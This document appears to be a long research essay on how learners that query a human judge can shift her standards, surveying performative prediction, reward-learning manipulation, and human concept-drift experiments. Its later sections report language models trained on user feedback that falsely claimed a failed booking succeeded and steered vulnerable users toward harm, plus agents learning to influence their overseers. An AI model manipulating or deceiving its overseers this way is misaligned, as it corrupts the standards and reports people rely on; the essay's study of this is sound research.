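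One of the transition maps that Brown and colleagues discuss mixes a fraction of the new response into the old distribution. This is the adaptation-level rule in a different setting. We can write that rule as new c = (1 − a)c + ax, with the severity x of the query in place of the response to a model, and then ask which outcomes are stable. Suppose the assistant always asks about a case exactly at its estimate of the manager's criterion. If the estimate is right, then x = c, the criterion stays where it is, and the estimate needs no correction. This is true if her criterion is 60, but it is just as true if it is 20 or 95. Every point on the scale is stable. (The theorem's promise of a unique stable pair doesn't apply, because with a = 0.1 the next criterion depends on the current one with a weight of 0.9, well above 0.5.)

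If the manager's criterion tends to return to a home value of 60, then 60 is the only stable point for an assistant that asks about cases at its current estimate, and the process ends at her own standard. It ends there because her criterion has this tendency, and the assistant would look just as settled if it didn't.

Memory can also make a process look settled before it is. In the forecasting example, if the manager moves only a fifth of the way from her previous share towards 0.3 + 0.3θ in each round, a retraining assistant closes 14% of the remaining gap per round instead of 70%. If she starts at 30%, she reaches about 40% after ten rounds and is then moving by less than half a percentage point per round, with nearly 3 points still to go. High accuracy is not a reliable sign of stability either. Brown and colleagues simulated loan applicants who adapt to a bank's model at different speeds,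 and found that the model became accurate much sooner than it became stable, except under the strongest response they tried.

*A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (2021) describes models in which a human labeller's performance depends on the query, improves as the labeller learns, or declines through exhaustion or boredom. These models define performance relative to an optimal label for each query, so they can describe a manager who gets worse at reporting her standard, but not one whose standard changes.

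Once the judge has a state, a learner can also benefit from planning ahead. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that the stateful problem has the form of a Markov decision process, the usual setting for reinforcement learning, with the current distribution as the state and the choice of model as the action. Tsoy and colleagues show that when people react to forecasts with a delay, a learner that optimizes for one round makes an unbiased forecast, while one that optimizes for two rounds biases the first forecast to make people more predictable in the second.

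### Agreement without recovery

Stability shows only that the learner and the judge agree, not that the learner has recovered the standard the judge had before questioning began.

Two managers could both follow the formula q = 0.3 + 0.3θ for different reasons. The first would forbid 30% of requests without a forecast, and each point of an announced forecast adds 0.3 of a point. The second would forbid 42.9% without a forecast, and when one is announced she gives her own view a weight of 0.7 and the forecast a weight of 0.3. The formulas are identical because 0.7 × 0.429 is 0.3. Retraining settles at 42.9% with either manager. This is the second manager's own standard, but retraining has raised the share the first manager forbids by almost 13 points.

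No series of forecasts can distinguish the two, because they respond identically to every forecast. A batch without any forecast would distinguish them. This remedy is harder to apply when the queries themselves exert the influence, because nobody can give a verdict on a case without considering it. The nearest equivalent is the manager's first verdict, which no earlier query has affected, but a single verdict is little evidence of where her criterion lies.

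Tsoy and colleagues model people as compromisers. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, adopts the additive picture, in which the average outcome is a *stable signal*, a component that the model doesn't affect, plus some multiple of the model's own prediction. If the signal and the strength of the feedback are both constant, two rounds of retraining are enough to calculate both, which is the most encouraging result available for anyone who wants to recover the original standard. Our assistant announced 0, then 0.3, then 0.39. The second change was 0.3 times the first, so the feedback strength is 0.3, and subtracting its effect leaves a signal of 0.3. This calculation undoes the influence for the first manager, but for the compromiser it gives 30%, which is wrong.

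Hardt shows that it also fails if the feedback changes over time. For example, it would fail if a manager trusted the assistant a little more each week, because the learner could no longer tell a change in her trust from a change in her view.

Hardt's other main result covers feedback so strong that plain retraining would diverge. Adding a penalty on large predictions makes retraining converge to a multiple of the stable signal. The learner then gets the pattern across different cases right but not the overall level. The level matters for a prohibition because an assistant could know that emailing the payroll is worse than deleting drafts and still be wrong about which of them the manager forbids. The pattern can also be wrong if the manager is more suggestible about some cases than others. Suppose the signals for two kinds of request are 0.30 and 0.35, and the feedback strengths are 0.3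 and 0.1. Retraining settles at about 0.43 for the first and 0.39 for the second, which reverses their order.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the broadest guarantee of stability. The guarantee is stated in terms of *regret*, the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single model on the same data. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Several standard learning algorithms, including online gradient descent, have sublinear regret. Farina and Perdomo prove that if such an algorithm runs for T rounds and the learner then picks at random among the T models it used, the mixture is stable to within the average regret per round. They assume nothing about how people respond to the models. A version of the theorem also holds when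 the data depend on the whole history, as they would with a judge who remembers every query.

This requires very little of the judge. Suppose a contrarian manager forbids every request when the assistant forecasts a 50% or lower chance that she will forbid it, and allows every request when the forecast is higher. No single forecast is stable. An assistant that retrains on the last batch of verdicts alternates between 0% and 100% forever, as Perdomo and colleagues showed with a similar example. If it instead forecasts the average of all her verdicts so far, its forecasts run 0%, 100%, 50%, 67%, 50%, 60% and so on, approaching 50%. The mixture of these forecasts becomes stable, because no fixed forecast would have done much better on the verdicts she actually gave. Yet the assistant has not recovered a standard, because she has none and her verdicts depend entirely on the forecast.

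The proof holds the verdicts fixed and tests whether another model would have fitted them better. It doesn't cover what the judge would have said under different influence. This omission isn't a flaw in the theorem, which is about preventing endless retraining, but it means a designer can't cite the theorem as evidence that a learner has been faithful to the judge.

A second paper by the same pair, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), reduces the number of models a learner has to try. For convex losses and a model with d parameters, about d log(1/ε) models are enough to get within ε of stability (ε is now the permitted error, not the sensitivity), whereas earlier methods needed a number polynomial in 1/ε. If the influence is no stronger than the threshold for retraining, the average of the mixture is itself a stable model. Above the threshold, finding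 a single stable model can be PPAD-hard, which puts it among equilibrium problems that researchers believe have no efficient general solution. If the data come from a person, fewer models could mean fewer rounds of influence before she and the learner agree, but this would not make their agreement more meaningful.

### Drift that the learner didn't cause

An older branch of learning theory deals with *concept drift*, in which what is to be learned changes over time. It usually treats the change as *exogenous*, meaning that it would have happened whatever the learner did. The manager's drift is exogenous if she becomes stricter because she read about a data breach at a rival company, but *endogenous* if she becomes stricter because the assistant has stopped showing her clear violations.

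Most real cases probably contain some of each. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, combine them in one formula:

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ)D(θ) + αₜPₜ

Pₜ is the part of the data that changes for outside reasons, and αₜ is its share in round t. The stable model now moves as Pₜ changes, so retraining has to follow it. Lee and Zrnic show that, under conditions like those of Perdomo and colleagues, retraining's total excess loss relative to this moving target is at most proportional to a constant plus the total distance the target moves. Retraining does well if outside conditions change slowly and may do badly if they change abruptly. A large outside share also makes convergence easier because it reduces the learner's influence on the data. If half of the manager's verdicts followed a company policy of forbidding 80% of requests, her formula would become 0.55 + 0.15θ, and a point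 added to the forecast would move her half as much as before.

Exogenous and endogenous drift require opposite treatment of old answers. After the data breach, last month's verdicts are out of date and the assistant should rely on recent ones, as retraining does. But if the questions have shifted the judge's standard, her early verdicts are the least affected, and discarding them loses the best evidence of her original standard. Either kind of drift can produce a log of steadily stricter verdicts.

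### Measuring the influence

Telling them apart requires a comparison with what the judge would have said if the learner had acted differently. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) proposed a measure of this kind, called performative power, partly for use in antitrust debates about online platforms. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) defines it for a group of participants and a set of actions open to a firm. For each action, the definition compares every participant's data with what the data would have been under that action. The firm's power is the largest average difference that any one action would produce.

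We can apply this to one judge by treating sequences of queries as the actions. Under the adaptation-level rule, the furthest that ten queries between 10 and 90 can move the manager's criterion is from 60 to 27, as the ten queries at 10 did in the earlier calculation. If the assistant may only ask within 5 points of her current criterion, ten queries can move it by at most 5 points. We can calculate these limits without knowing what the assistant is trying to do. *Performative Power* also shows that a firm with little power can do no better than ordinary supervised learning, so limiting an assistant's power would limit what it could gain by steering her.

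These figures come from an assumed rule, so somebody would still have to run the comparison with a real judge. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) offer CheckerBoard, a method for data streams. It divides the cases into groups and assigns each group a prediction regardless of the truth, then swaps the predictions after a set period. If cases of some kind become more common whenever they receive a certain prediction, the predictions are probably influencing the stream. Outside changes don't usually coincide with the swaps, so the method can often filter them out. Ordinary drift detectors can detect that a stream has changed but can't show whether the predictions changed it.

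Gower-Winter and colleagues tested CheckerBoard on simulated streams of 100,000 cases and on three real datasets with artificial feedback added. CheckerBoard detected nearly all but the weakest feedback in the water-quality and loan data. It detected none in the credit-card data, where only 0.172% of cases were fraudulent. It also raised false alarms in up to 20% of the runs without feedback, although the statistical test used a significance level of 1%.

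The method would need substantial adapting for the office manager. She can't judge 100,000 cases, and clear violations might be as rare in her files as fraud is among card payments. CheckerBoard also tests for changes in which cases arrive, whereas an assistant that asks questions chooses the cases itself, and her verdicts on them may change instead. A version for judges would have to alternate the forecasts or the preceding queries and compare her verdicts on similar cases. If it used forecasts, some would have to be deliberately wrong, as some of CheckerBoard's classifications are.

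Gower-Winter and colleagues found that detection also has to happen before the deployed model stabilises the stream, because after that the data stop changing and there is nothing left to detect.

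## When a learner gains by moving the judge

Whether a learner gains by shifting a judge's criterion depends on what its designers reward. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the assistant earns 10 points for clearing out old drafts, but only if the manager has allowed it, and that it can ask her the same questions in either of two orders. She allows the clear-out with probability 0.3 after the first order and 0.6 after the second.

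If the designers reward the assistant for later doing what she allowed, the first order earns it 3 points on average and the second earns it 6. It would choose the second order even if that required extra queries that reduced its total by 2 points. If they instead give it 1 point for correctly recording her verdict, it gets 1 point with either order, so it has no reason to prefer or avoid the looser standard.

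Accurate reporting can also mean forecasting the manager's verdict before she gives it. The learner again gains when her probability of approving moves away from 50%. If the learner knows the probabilities, its expected squared loss is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 after the first order and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 after the second, so it does slightly better with the stricter manager. If the second order raised her probability of approving to 0.9, the loss would fall to 0.09 and the learner would do better with the more lenient manager.

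Changing the scoring rule only partly helps. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) shows that even strictly proper rules, the standard way to reward honest forecasts, can reward an expert for manipulating the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that when there are two possible outcomes and the forecast has limited influence on them, some rules make the expert's best forecast as close as desired to one that stays accurate after it is announced. With more than two outcomes this is impossible. If a manager can answer "ask me each time" as well as yes or no, there are three outcomes, so the favourable result does not apply.

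### Learning the reward while earning it

The assistant that gains from the second order is learning what it should do while benefiting from the answer. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) formalises such agents. A *history* h is the full sequence of the agent's actions and the observations that follow them, here queries and verdicts. A *learning process* ρ is any rule that turns a complete history into probabilities over reward functions, P(R | h, ρ). This definition even covers an agent that writes down its own reward function and then reads it.

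In the manager's case, "allowed" leads to a reward function R₁ that rewards the clear-out, and "forbidden" leads to R₂, which penalises it. A process is *unriggable* if the agent's choices can't change the average reward function it expects to end up with. Ordinary learning about facts is unriggable, since nobody can expect in advance that looking at a coin will make heads more likely. But asking the manager the questions in the first order gives an average of 0.3R₁ + 0.7R₂, and the second order gives 0.6R₁ + 0.4R₂, so this process is *riggable*.

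A process is *uninfluenceable* if it meets a stricter condition:

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h, ξ), summed over environments μ

An environment μ is one way the world might be, ξ is the agent's prior over environments, and η is a fixed rule that assigns each environment its correct reward function. The history then matters only as evidence about the environment, which the agent's questions didn't influence.

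Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the difference with a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what one parent says. If the parents always agree, asking either one reveals the same settled fact, so the process is uninfluenceable. If the mother always says "banker" and the father always says "doctor", the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask, so the process is riggable. If each parent is independently as likely to say "banker" as "doctor", the chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable, because when the parents would give different answers, the career depends on which one the child asks.

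An unriggable process can still be open to manipulation. Suppose the clear-out earns the assistant 10 points in busy weeks and 2 in quiet ones, half the weeks are busy, and the assistant must choose an order of questions before it knows which kind of week is coming. One order leads the manager to allow the clear-out only in quiet weeks, the other only in busy weeks. The assistant expects 1 point from the first order and 5 from the second, but checking only the manager's overall approval rate would not reveal this difference, because she allows the clear-out half the time either way.

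Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse, that if the set of environments is large enough, any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average rewards. The match is only algebraic, so for the child with independent parents, the counterpart can produce a reward that neither parent recommended. If both parents vote for "banker", the result is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

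A riggable process can make an agent choose something that is worse by every standard it might learn. Suppose a child can ask either parent which career to pursue. Being a banker is worth 10 points, being a doctor is worth 1, and asking the mother subtracts 1 point whatever the career. If the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child asks the mother, because 9 is more than 1. But asking the father would have scored one point more under either reward function. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process produces this kind of sacrifice under some relabelling of its reward functions.

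They also trained simple agents on a small grid with these two careers. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent with the riggable process learned not to ask. Without an answer, it gave the two careers equal weight, so it could go straight for the banker's money and count half its value. It valued this plan at 4.9 points, but the plan scored −0.1 by the parents' standard. Similarly, an office assistant might never ask about the signed contracts because it expects a refusal.

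Their remedy is to fix a default behaviour in advance and define the right reward function as the one the agent would have learned by following that default. With the first order as the default, the assistant may clear out the drafts only if the manager would have allowed it after the first order. It gains nothing from approval that exists only because of the second order. On the grid, the default was to ask the mother. When both parents would have said "doctor", an agent with this remedy already knew her answer, so it went straight for the doctor's reward without asking.

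The remedy stops the learner from gaining by steering the judge, but it simply stipulates that the default answer is correct, as the experiments did with the mother's answer. If the manager had no standard before the questions started, it's hard to see why her verdict after the first order should be more truly hers than her verdict after another order. The simplest way to find out what she would have said is to use the first order, so in practice the remedy comes close to choosing the questioning procedure beforehand. Armstrong and colleagues accept that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, and that designers would have to settle much in advance.

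Koen Holtman raised a different objection in a comment on *Learning and manipulating learning*, a plain-language account of the paper. If the designers fix the reward function from the start as the amount the human teacher smiles, the agent has nothing left to learn about its reward. The process is then uninfluenceable, but the agent still gains by drugging the teacher. Likewise, an assistant with a fixed reward for every approval would be uninfluenceable and would gain from each query that loosened the manager's standard. The condition therefore protects the agent's objective from tampering, but it protects the judge only if that objective doesn't reward changing her.

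### Which of her standards should count

Holtman's objection suggests putting the judge's changing mind into the model. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, do this with a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process has a single reward function. The dynamic version adds the person's cognitive state θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, and gives each θ its own reward function. An action can change both the outside state s and θ:

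T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

A system influences the person if θ develops differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an *incentive* for influence if every policy that is best under that objective influences the person.

Their main example is a recommender that can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and the manager's case has the same structure. Each week the assistant either asks a loosening series of questions and clears out drafts, or does nothing. The manager starts out strict, becomes lenient after a week of loosening, and is strict again after a week without it. A week of loosening scores −10 by her strict standard and +10 by her lenient one, and doing nothing scores 0 by both. The table applies the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare.

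| Objective | Standard that scores each week | Best policy here |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The one she holds that week | Loosen, if planning three or more weeks ahead |
| Final reward | The one she holds at the end | Loosen, even over a single week |
| Initial reward | The one she started with | Do nothing |
| Natural shifts reward | The one she would have held without the assistant | Do nothing |
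| Constrained real-time reward | That week's, but the assistant may not alter how her standard develops | Do nothing |
| Myopic reward | That week's, ignoring all later weeks | Do nothing |
| Privileged reward | One that the designers select | Depends on the selection |
| ParetoUD | Every standard she could come to hold, each of which must rate the policy at least as highly as doing nothing | Do nothing |

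Real-time reward permits a loss of 10 in the first week because each later week brings a gain of 10. Final reward is worse because it gives no weight to the manager's original standard. Carroll and colleagues think this objective resembles the usual way of training language models on human feedback, in which people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

The other objectives look safer only because of the manager's starting standard in this example. If she had been lenient in the first week, a learner maximising initial reward would keep her lenient forever, although she would have become strict again if left alone. Maximising initial reward can also lead people to reject the standard being served. Carroll and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's great ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life. An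 assistant that serves this ambition makes him a poet, and he then dislikes it. Natural shifts reward fails in the same way, because he would have kept the ambition without the assistant, and so does privileged reward if the designers select the ambition.

Myopic reward favours clickbait, which earns reward at once but loses the user's trust later. A longer horizon fixes this but can give the learner a reason to change the judge's standard. For a simple class of cases with one irreversible change of standard, Carroll and colleagues prove that real-time reward will favour making the change over a long enough horizon if the average reward afterwards is higher than any available without it. This complicates the recommendation in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) to replace short-term preference satisfaction with objectives that account for long-term well-being. Extending the horizon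 is fine if the objective measures well-being, but if the objective adds up approvals, a longer horizon gives the learner more time to gain from loosening the judge's standard.

The two remaining objectives are the most cautious. ParetoUD, short for Pareto efficiency with unambiguous desirability, would let the assistant delete exact duplicates if the strict and lenient managers both welcomed it. But if even one reachable standard opposes an action, ParetoUD rules it out. This seriously limits a learner of prohibitions, because the doubtful cases it most needs to settle are those on which the manager's possible standards disagree. The constrained objective has a similar problem, since asking a question may alter her standard.

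Kanwal and Tran start from the problem that ParetoUD is too cautious. They regard asking people about their preferences as intervening in how those preferences form, so they would limit influence instead of trying to eliminate it. They propose capping the conflict between a person's immediate wants and deeper values, and also capping how much the person's final preferences would lead them to regret the whole course of events. On its own, the cap on regret has the same weakness as final reward, because a manager whom the assistant has made lenient will not regret becoming lenient. Kanwal and Tran add limits on manipulation, but their proposal is a sketch without experiments, and somebody still has to choose the limits.

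*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that designers should follow legitimate changes in moral preferences and sometimes ignore illegitimate ones, which requires knowing why the preference changed. Carroll and colleagues reach a similar conclusion mathematically. Suppose one manager becomes lenient because she has learned about the nightly backups, and another because a run of lurid questions has worn her down. Most people would approve of only the first change, but the two cases can have identical transitions and rewards, so no objective based only on the formal structure can distinguish them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the question from one changing user to a population, where the differences and links between people also matter.

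### Incentives that nobody designed

A learner may pursue influence even if its designers avoid every objective that rewards influence. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study learners that change the distribution of their own inputs. An incentive is *present* if some behaviour would improve the learner's performance. It is *hidden* if the learner wouldn't learn that behaviour even with unlimited training, and *revealed* if it would. A small change to the training method can reveal a hidden incentive.

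The company could train twenty copies of the assistant, each with its own manager, to maximise the permitted work they do *today*. This training discourages loosening questions, because they take time today and increase permitted work only later. But on the last day of each month, the company also replaces the copies that did the least permitted work that day with duplicates of those that did the most. Copies that happened to ask loosening questions earlier in the month now have more permissions, so the company keeps and duplicates them. The replacement step therefore rewards influence over the manager, even though it uses the same measure of success as the training and nobody decided to reward influence.

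Krueger and colleagues built a minimal test of this. On each turn, an agent can give up half a point to raise its next reward by a full point, but its training counts only the current reward, so it should never make this trade. Ordinary training almost always produced agents that didn't. When the researchers added population-based training, which periodically copies the best learners over the worst, many agents learned to make the trade, especially in large populations. Agents trained with a method called Q-learning sometimes learned to make it even without such selection. They tended to repeat their previous action, so they usually made the trade on the same turn that they received the benefit of the previous one. In three of five runs, the agent kept making the trade 80–90% of the time.

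In a simulated news service, population-based training made the recommender more accurate but also changed users' interests faster and further. Krueger and colleagues had designed the simulated users so that reading about a topic increased their interest in it. The experiment shows that a training method can exploit this tendency, but it doesn't show that real readers have it. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate.

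The proposed fix, *context swapping*, rotates learners through copies of the environment so that a different learner collects the benefit of any influence. Similarly, one could separate whoever chooses the questions from whoever benefits from the answers. Context swapping worked well in the minimal tests but poorly in the news simulation. Even where it works, it only removes a reason to change people. Krueger and colleagues point out that it doesn't give the learner a reason to preserve people's preferences, and that influence can still happen by accident.

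### Changed feedback and changed standards

The grid agents and the simulated recommender show that learners pursue these incentives when their environment contains them, and language models do too. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Although the models had already had safety training, they learned harmful ways to win approval within a few rounds. However, they mostly learned to get better feedback rather than to change what users approve of.

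In one setting, the model tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. The user's standard didn't change, since she still wanted a ticket and would have been angry to learn the truth. In another setting, some simulated users gave high ratings to a therapy chatbot that encouraged their drug use or violence. When only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. These users' ratings already favoured harmful replies, so the model didn't need to change anyone's standard.

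Two results come closer to a change in what the user wants. When the researchers used another model to filter out booking conversations it judged harmful from the training data, the trained model stopped lying and instead nudged users away from making the trip. In a third setting, the model talked undecided users into harmful actions. The simulated users enjoyed these actions and so rated the model's later replies more highly. Williams and colleagues call this third setting unrealistic, and language models played the users in all the experiments. The researchers also tried training over up to ten steps of conversation, but this was unstable and produced no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps. This is weak evidence against the worry about long horizons, because the researchers suspect their optimiser wasn't good enough to exploit longer conversations.

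The evidence from real people is also about feedback. Williams and colleagues cite a user study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human ratings misled people into approving wrong answers to factual and coding questions. Those people misjudged whether an answer was right, and there's no sign that they had begun to accept answers they knew were wrong. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, deliberately changed people's stated preferences while keeping the task's rewards fixed. Participants compared short stretches of behaviour. Showing them calculated scores, or training them to compare the stretches in a particular way, brought their stated preferences close to the pattern the researchers wanted. Changing only the wording of the question had a significant effect in some cases. So a judge's answers can change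 considerably while the rewards behind them stay the same. In that study, though, the researchers chose the interventions, and no system learned to use them.

None of these experiments trained a learner on real judges and then tested whether the judges' standards had changed. A rise in approvals wouldn't show that they had, because deception or a new interpretation of the question could also cause it. It would be better evidence if the manager still approved after learning everything the assistant had hidden, and gave the same answer some weeks later to a colleague who had nothing to gain from it.

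## Experiments that change how common violations are

Experimenters can shift people's standards without deceiving them or giving them any reason to change their minds. Making one kind of case rarer can be enough. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) did this in six of the seven studies in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*. Most of the studies used coloured dots or faces, but in the last one people decided which scientific experiments to permit, which is much closer to the office manager's task.

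### A mock ethics board

Levari and colleagues wrote 381 short proposals for experiments on adult volunteers. They had 361 people in the United States rate whether each experiment should go ahead, from 1 ("definitely not") to 7 ("definitely"), and kept 273 on which the raters largely agreed. They classed 113 of these as ethical (an average rating above 6), 80 as ambiguous (above 4 and up to 6) and 80 as unethical (4 or below). In one ethical proposal, participants list the cities they would most like to visit. In an ambiguous one, researchers hand out a plant as a natural remedy for itching, although it causes itching, and record the reaction. In an unethical one, participants lick a piece of frozen human faeces. The label "ambiguous" is slightly misleading, because every proposal in that category scored above the midpoint of the scale, which means that the raters leaned, on average, towards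 allowing it.

Then 84 Harvard students acted as ethics reviewers, each approving or rejecting 240 proposals. For half of the students, the share of unethical proposals stayed at a third. For the others, it was a third for the first 96 decisions, then fell in steps to about 4% for the last 72.

The students with the stable mix rejected ambiguous proposals about as often in their last 48 decisions as in their first 48, so boredom, practice and a long run of verdicts did not shift the standard by themselves. The students for whom unethical proposals had become rare rejected more of the ambiguous ones than they had at the start. Levari and colleagues call this *prevalence-induced concept change*, where prevalence means the share of cases that clearly belong to the category.

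The three-way interaction (b = 5.10, 95% confidence interval 3.09 to 7.10) compares the two groups on how much the link between a proposal's rating and its chance of rejection changed over the session. The interval is far from zero, so the groups almost certainly diverged. But we can't read the size of the shift from the estimate, because it is not in percentage points.

Devine and colleagues later repeated the ethics task and a dots task with younger and older adults, which gives a better idea of the size of the shift. When unethical proposals became rare, the share of younger adults who would refuse one proposal rose from 33% early on to 50% at the end. In the dots task, the share who called one purplish dot blue rose from 19% to 73%. Devine and colleagues admit that these examples are anecdotal, but they suggest that ethical standards shift much less than colour categories do.

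The evidence on ethics therefore comes from at least two experiments, though both used the same proposals and Levari was an author of both. The stakes were also low because the proposals were imaginary and a bad verdict harmed nobody, whereas the office manager has to deal with the consequences if the assistant deletes the wrong folder.

The students also kept seeing many harmless proposals. An assistant that asks only about doubtful cases would leave out both the harmless proposals and the clear violations, and the ethics experiments did not test that situation.

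### Warnings, instructions and payment

In the dot studies, students saw 800 or 1,000 dots for half a second each and called each one blue or not blue. The colours ranged from purple to blue. In the basic version, half the dots came from the blue half of the range for the first 200 trials, and this share then fell gradually to 6%. Students began to call some dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Levari and colleagues then varied the procedure to see what might prevent this.

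| Study | Students | Version | Estimated shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | Gradual drop in blue dots | 12.5 |
| 2 | 39 | Gradual drop, with a warning that it would happen | 21.7 |
| 3 | 91 | Gradual drop | 22.0 |
| 3 | | Gradual drop, with an instruction to be consistent | 27.8 |
| 3 | | Gradual drop, with the instruction and a cash bonus | 15.3 |
| 4 | 37 | Gradual drop | 15.9 |
| 4 | | Abrupt drop | 15.3 |
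| 5 | 22 | Gradual rise in blue dots | −8.1 |

The estimates are interactions of the same kind as the 5.10 in the ethics study, each measured against a group with a stable mix. The numbers of students include those stable groups. None of the remedies removed the shift. Compared with the ordinary group, the shift was smaller among students offered a bonus of $10 for each of the five most consistent, and larger among those given only the instruction. Levari and colleagues report both differences as statistically significant.

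Both differences are weak evidence of an effect. The gradual-drop conditions in studies 3 and 4 were identical, yet their estimates differ by 6.1, which is about as large as the apparent effect of the instruction or the bonus. Study 3 also had only about 23 students per group. The table doesn't justify telling the office manager's employer that paying her for consistency will help, and still less that asking her to be consistent will make things worse.

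The study found no clear difference between gradual and abrupt drops in blue dots, with about 12 students in each group. The estimated difference was 0.66, with an interval from −3.96 to 5.34, so the speed of the change could still matter by as much as a third of the whole effect. The study does show that the change doesn't have to be gradual, since students also shifted after an abrupt drop that they could have noticed.

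None of these studies tested the remedies on ethical judgements. Someone who sees a dot for half a second has little to judge it by except the earlier dots. The manager can reread a request, look up the company's policy or check what she decided last month, so a warning might help her more than it helped the students.

Study 5 reversed the change by making blue dots more common, and students then called fewer of the borderline dots blue. Sunstein (2023), in *Discerning Blue from Purple*, extends this to law and morality, arguing that conduct people once condemned may come to seem acceptable as terrible behaviour spreads. He draws on experiments like these and presents no new data, but his argument fits the adaptation-level prediction that severe requests make the manager more lenient.

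### When the judge learns whether she was right

Research on visual search had long found the opposite pattern. People who search luggage X-rays for weapons or scans for tumours miss a larger share of these targets when they are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, note that rarity alone can raise miss rates from 10% to 30% or 40%. In the terms used for the manager, the searchers' criterion rises, so they need stronger evidence before they report a target.

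Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, suspected that feedback explained the difference, since the students in the dot studies never learned whether an answer was right. They had people judge the dots online, once with feedback after every answer and once without, and analysed the results of 51 people. Partway through each condition, the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10%. People then called more of the borderline dots blue without feedback, as the students had, but fewer with feedback. A second experiment, with shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded, also produced shifts in opposite directions, although the shift without feedback appeared only in people who had not yet done the feedback condition.

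Lyu and colleagues think people keep track of different things in the two conditions. Without feedback, a person can notice only that she has been answering "no" a lot, and she may compensate by saying "yes" more readily. With feedback, she notices that most of her errors are now false alarms, and she becomes more reluctant to say "yes". The office manager, likewise, might realise that she hasn't forbidden anything all week and wonder whether she is paying attention. Compensating for too many "no" answers probably isn't the whole explanation for colours, since Aizenman and colleagues shifted the border between hues even when people used both answers equally often.

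Using feedback to prevent drift requires someone to decide the correct answers first. Lyu and colleagues did this by dividing the range of colours in half, and people who received feedback ended up with similar borders because the experimenters had defined "blue" for them. It would be odd to do this with a manager whose answers are supposed to define the prohibition, because if the assistant told her which of her verdicts were correct, she would be learning the assistant's standard.

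Feedback can itself cause errors in judgements that have right answers. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, collected more than 300,000 decisions from 803 people about whether a picture showed melanoma, a skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Melanomas made up 50% of the pictures in some blocks of 80 and 20% in others. With feedback, people were more reluctant to diagnose melanoma when it was rarer, and they missed more cases. Without feedback, they were very slightly more willing to diagnose it when it was rarer, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.47). In a sample this large, that suggests any shift without feedback was small, though 20% is also much less rare than 6%.

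After a block with feedback and few melanomas, people remained reluctant to diagnose melanoma in the next block, and the length of the gap between blocks made no significant difference. People with medical expertise were affected too. Blocks without feedback generally had no significant effect on the next block, but rarity had barely shifted anyone's criterion in those blocks, so there was little to carry over.

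Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people became more reluctant to report them, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. This shift was almost one standard deviation larger in comparisons where people received feedback after every answer, so some reluctance seems to remain without feedback. Both figures may be too high. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which can be a sign of publication bias, and usable data were available for fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons.

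In other tasks the reluctance disappears without feedback, but the opposite shift doesn't reliably replace it. Caruso and colleagues describe this result in two studies, one of road hazards and one of cancerous blood cells. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025), the blood cell study, tested experts as well as novices. Concepts may expand reliably only when people are free to decide where the boundary lies, as they are with "blue" and "unethical" but not with "cancer". If so, drift would be most likely in the cases where a learner needs a human judge. This is a guess, because the tasks differ in many other ways.

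False feedback can also shift a judge's criterion. In a mammogram study by Kunar and colleagues, summarised by Caruso and colleagues, the experimenters exaggerated how many cancers people had missed, and people became too ready to report cancer even though it was rare. An assistant that sent the manager false reports of her mistakes could shift her criterion in a similar way, including through feedback on anchor items, the fixed cases that a learner repeats to check for drift.

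### Rare cases or recent ones

Levari later found that more extreme examples of the rare category weaken the effect, which supports the range-frequency explanation. Robert Wilson offered a different explanation. He fitted his equation for past cases and past verdicts to Levari and colleagues' data and concluded that ordinary effects of one trial on the next account for the shift. These effects are present even when the mix is stable, and Wilson could predict how far people's concept would expand when the mix changed from their behaviour with a stable mix.

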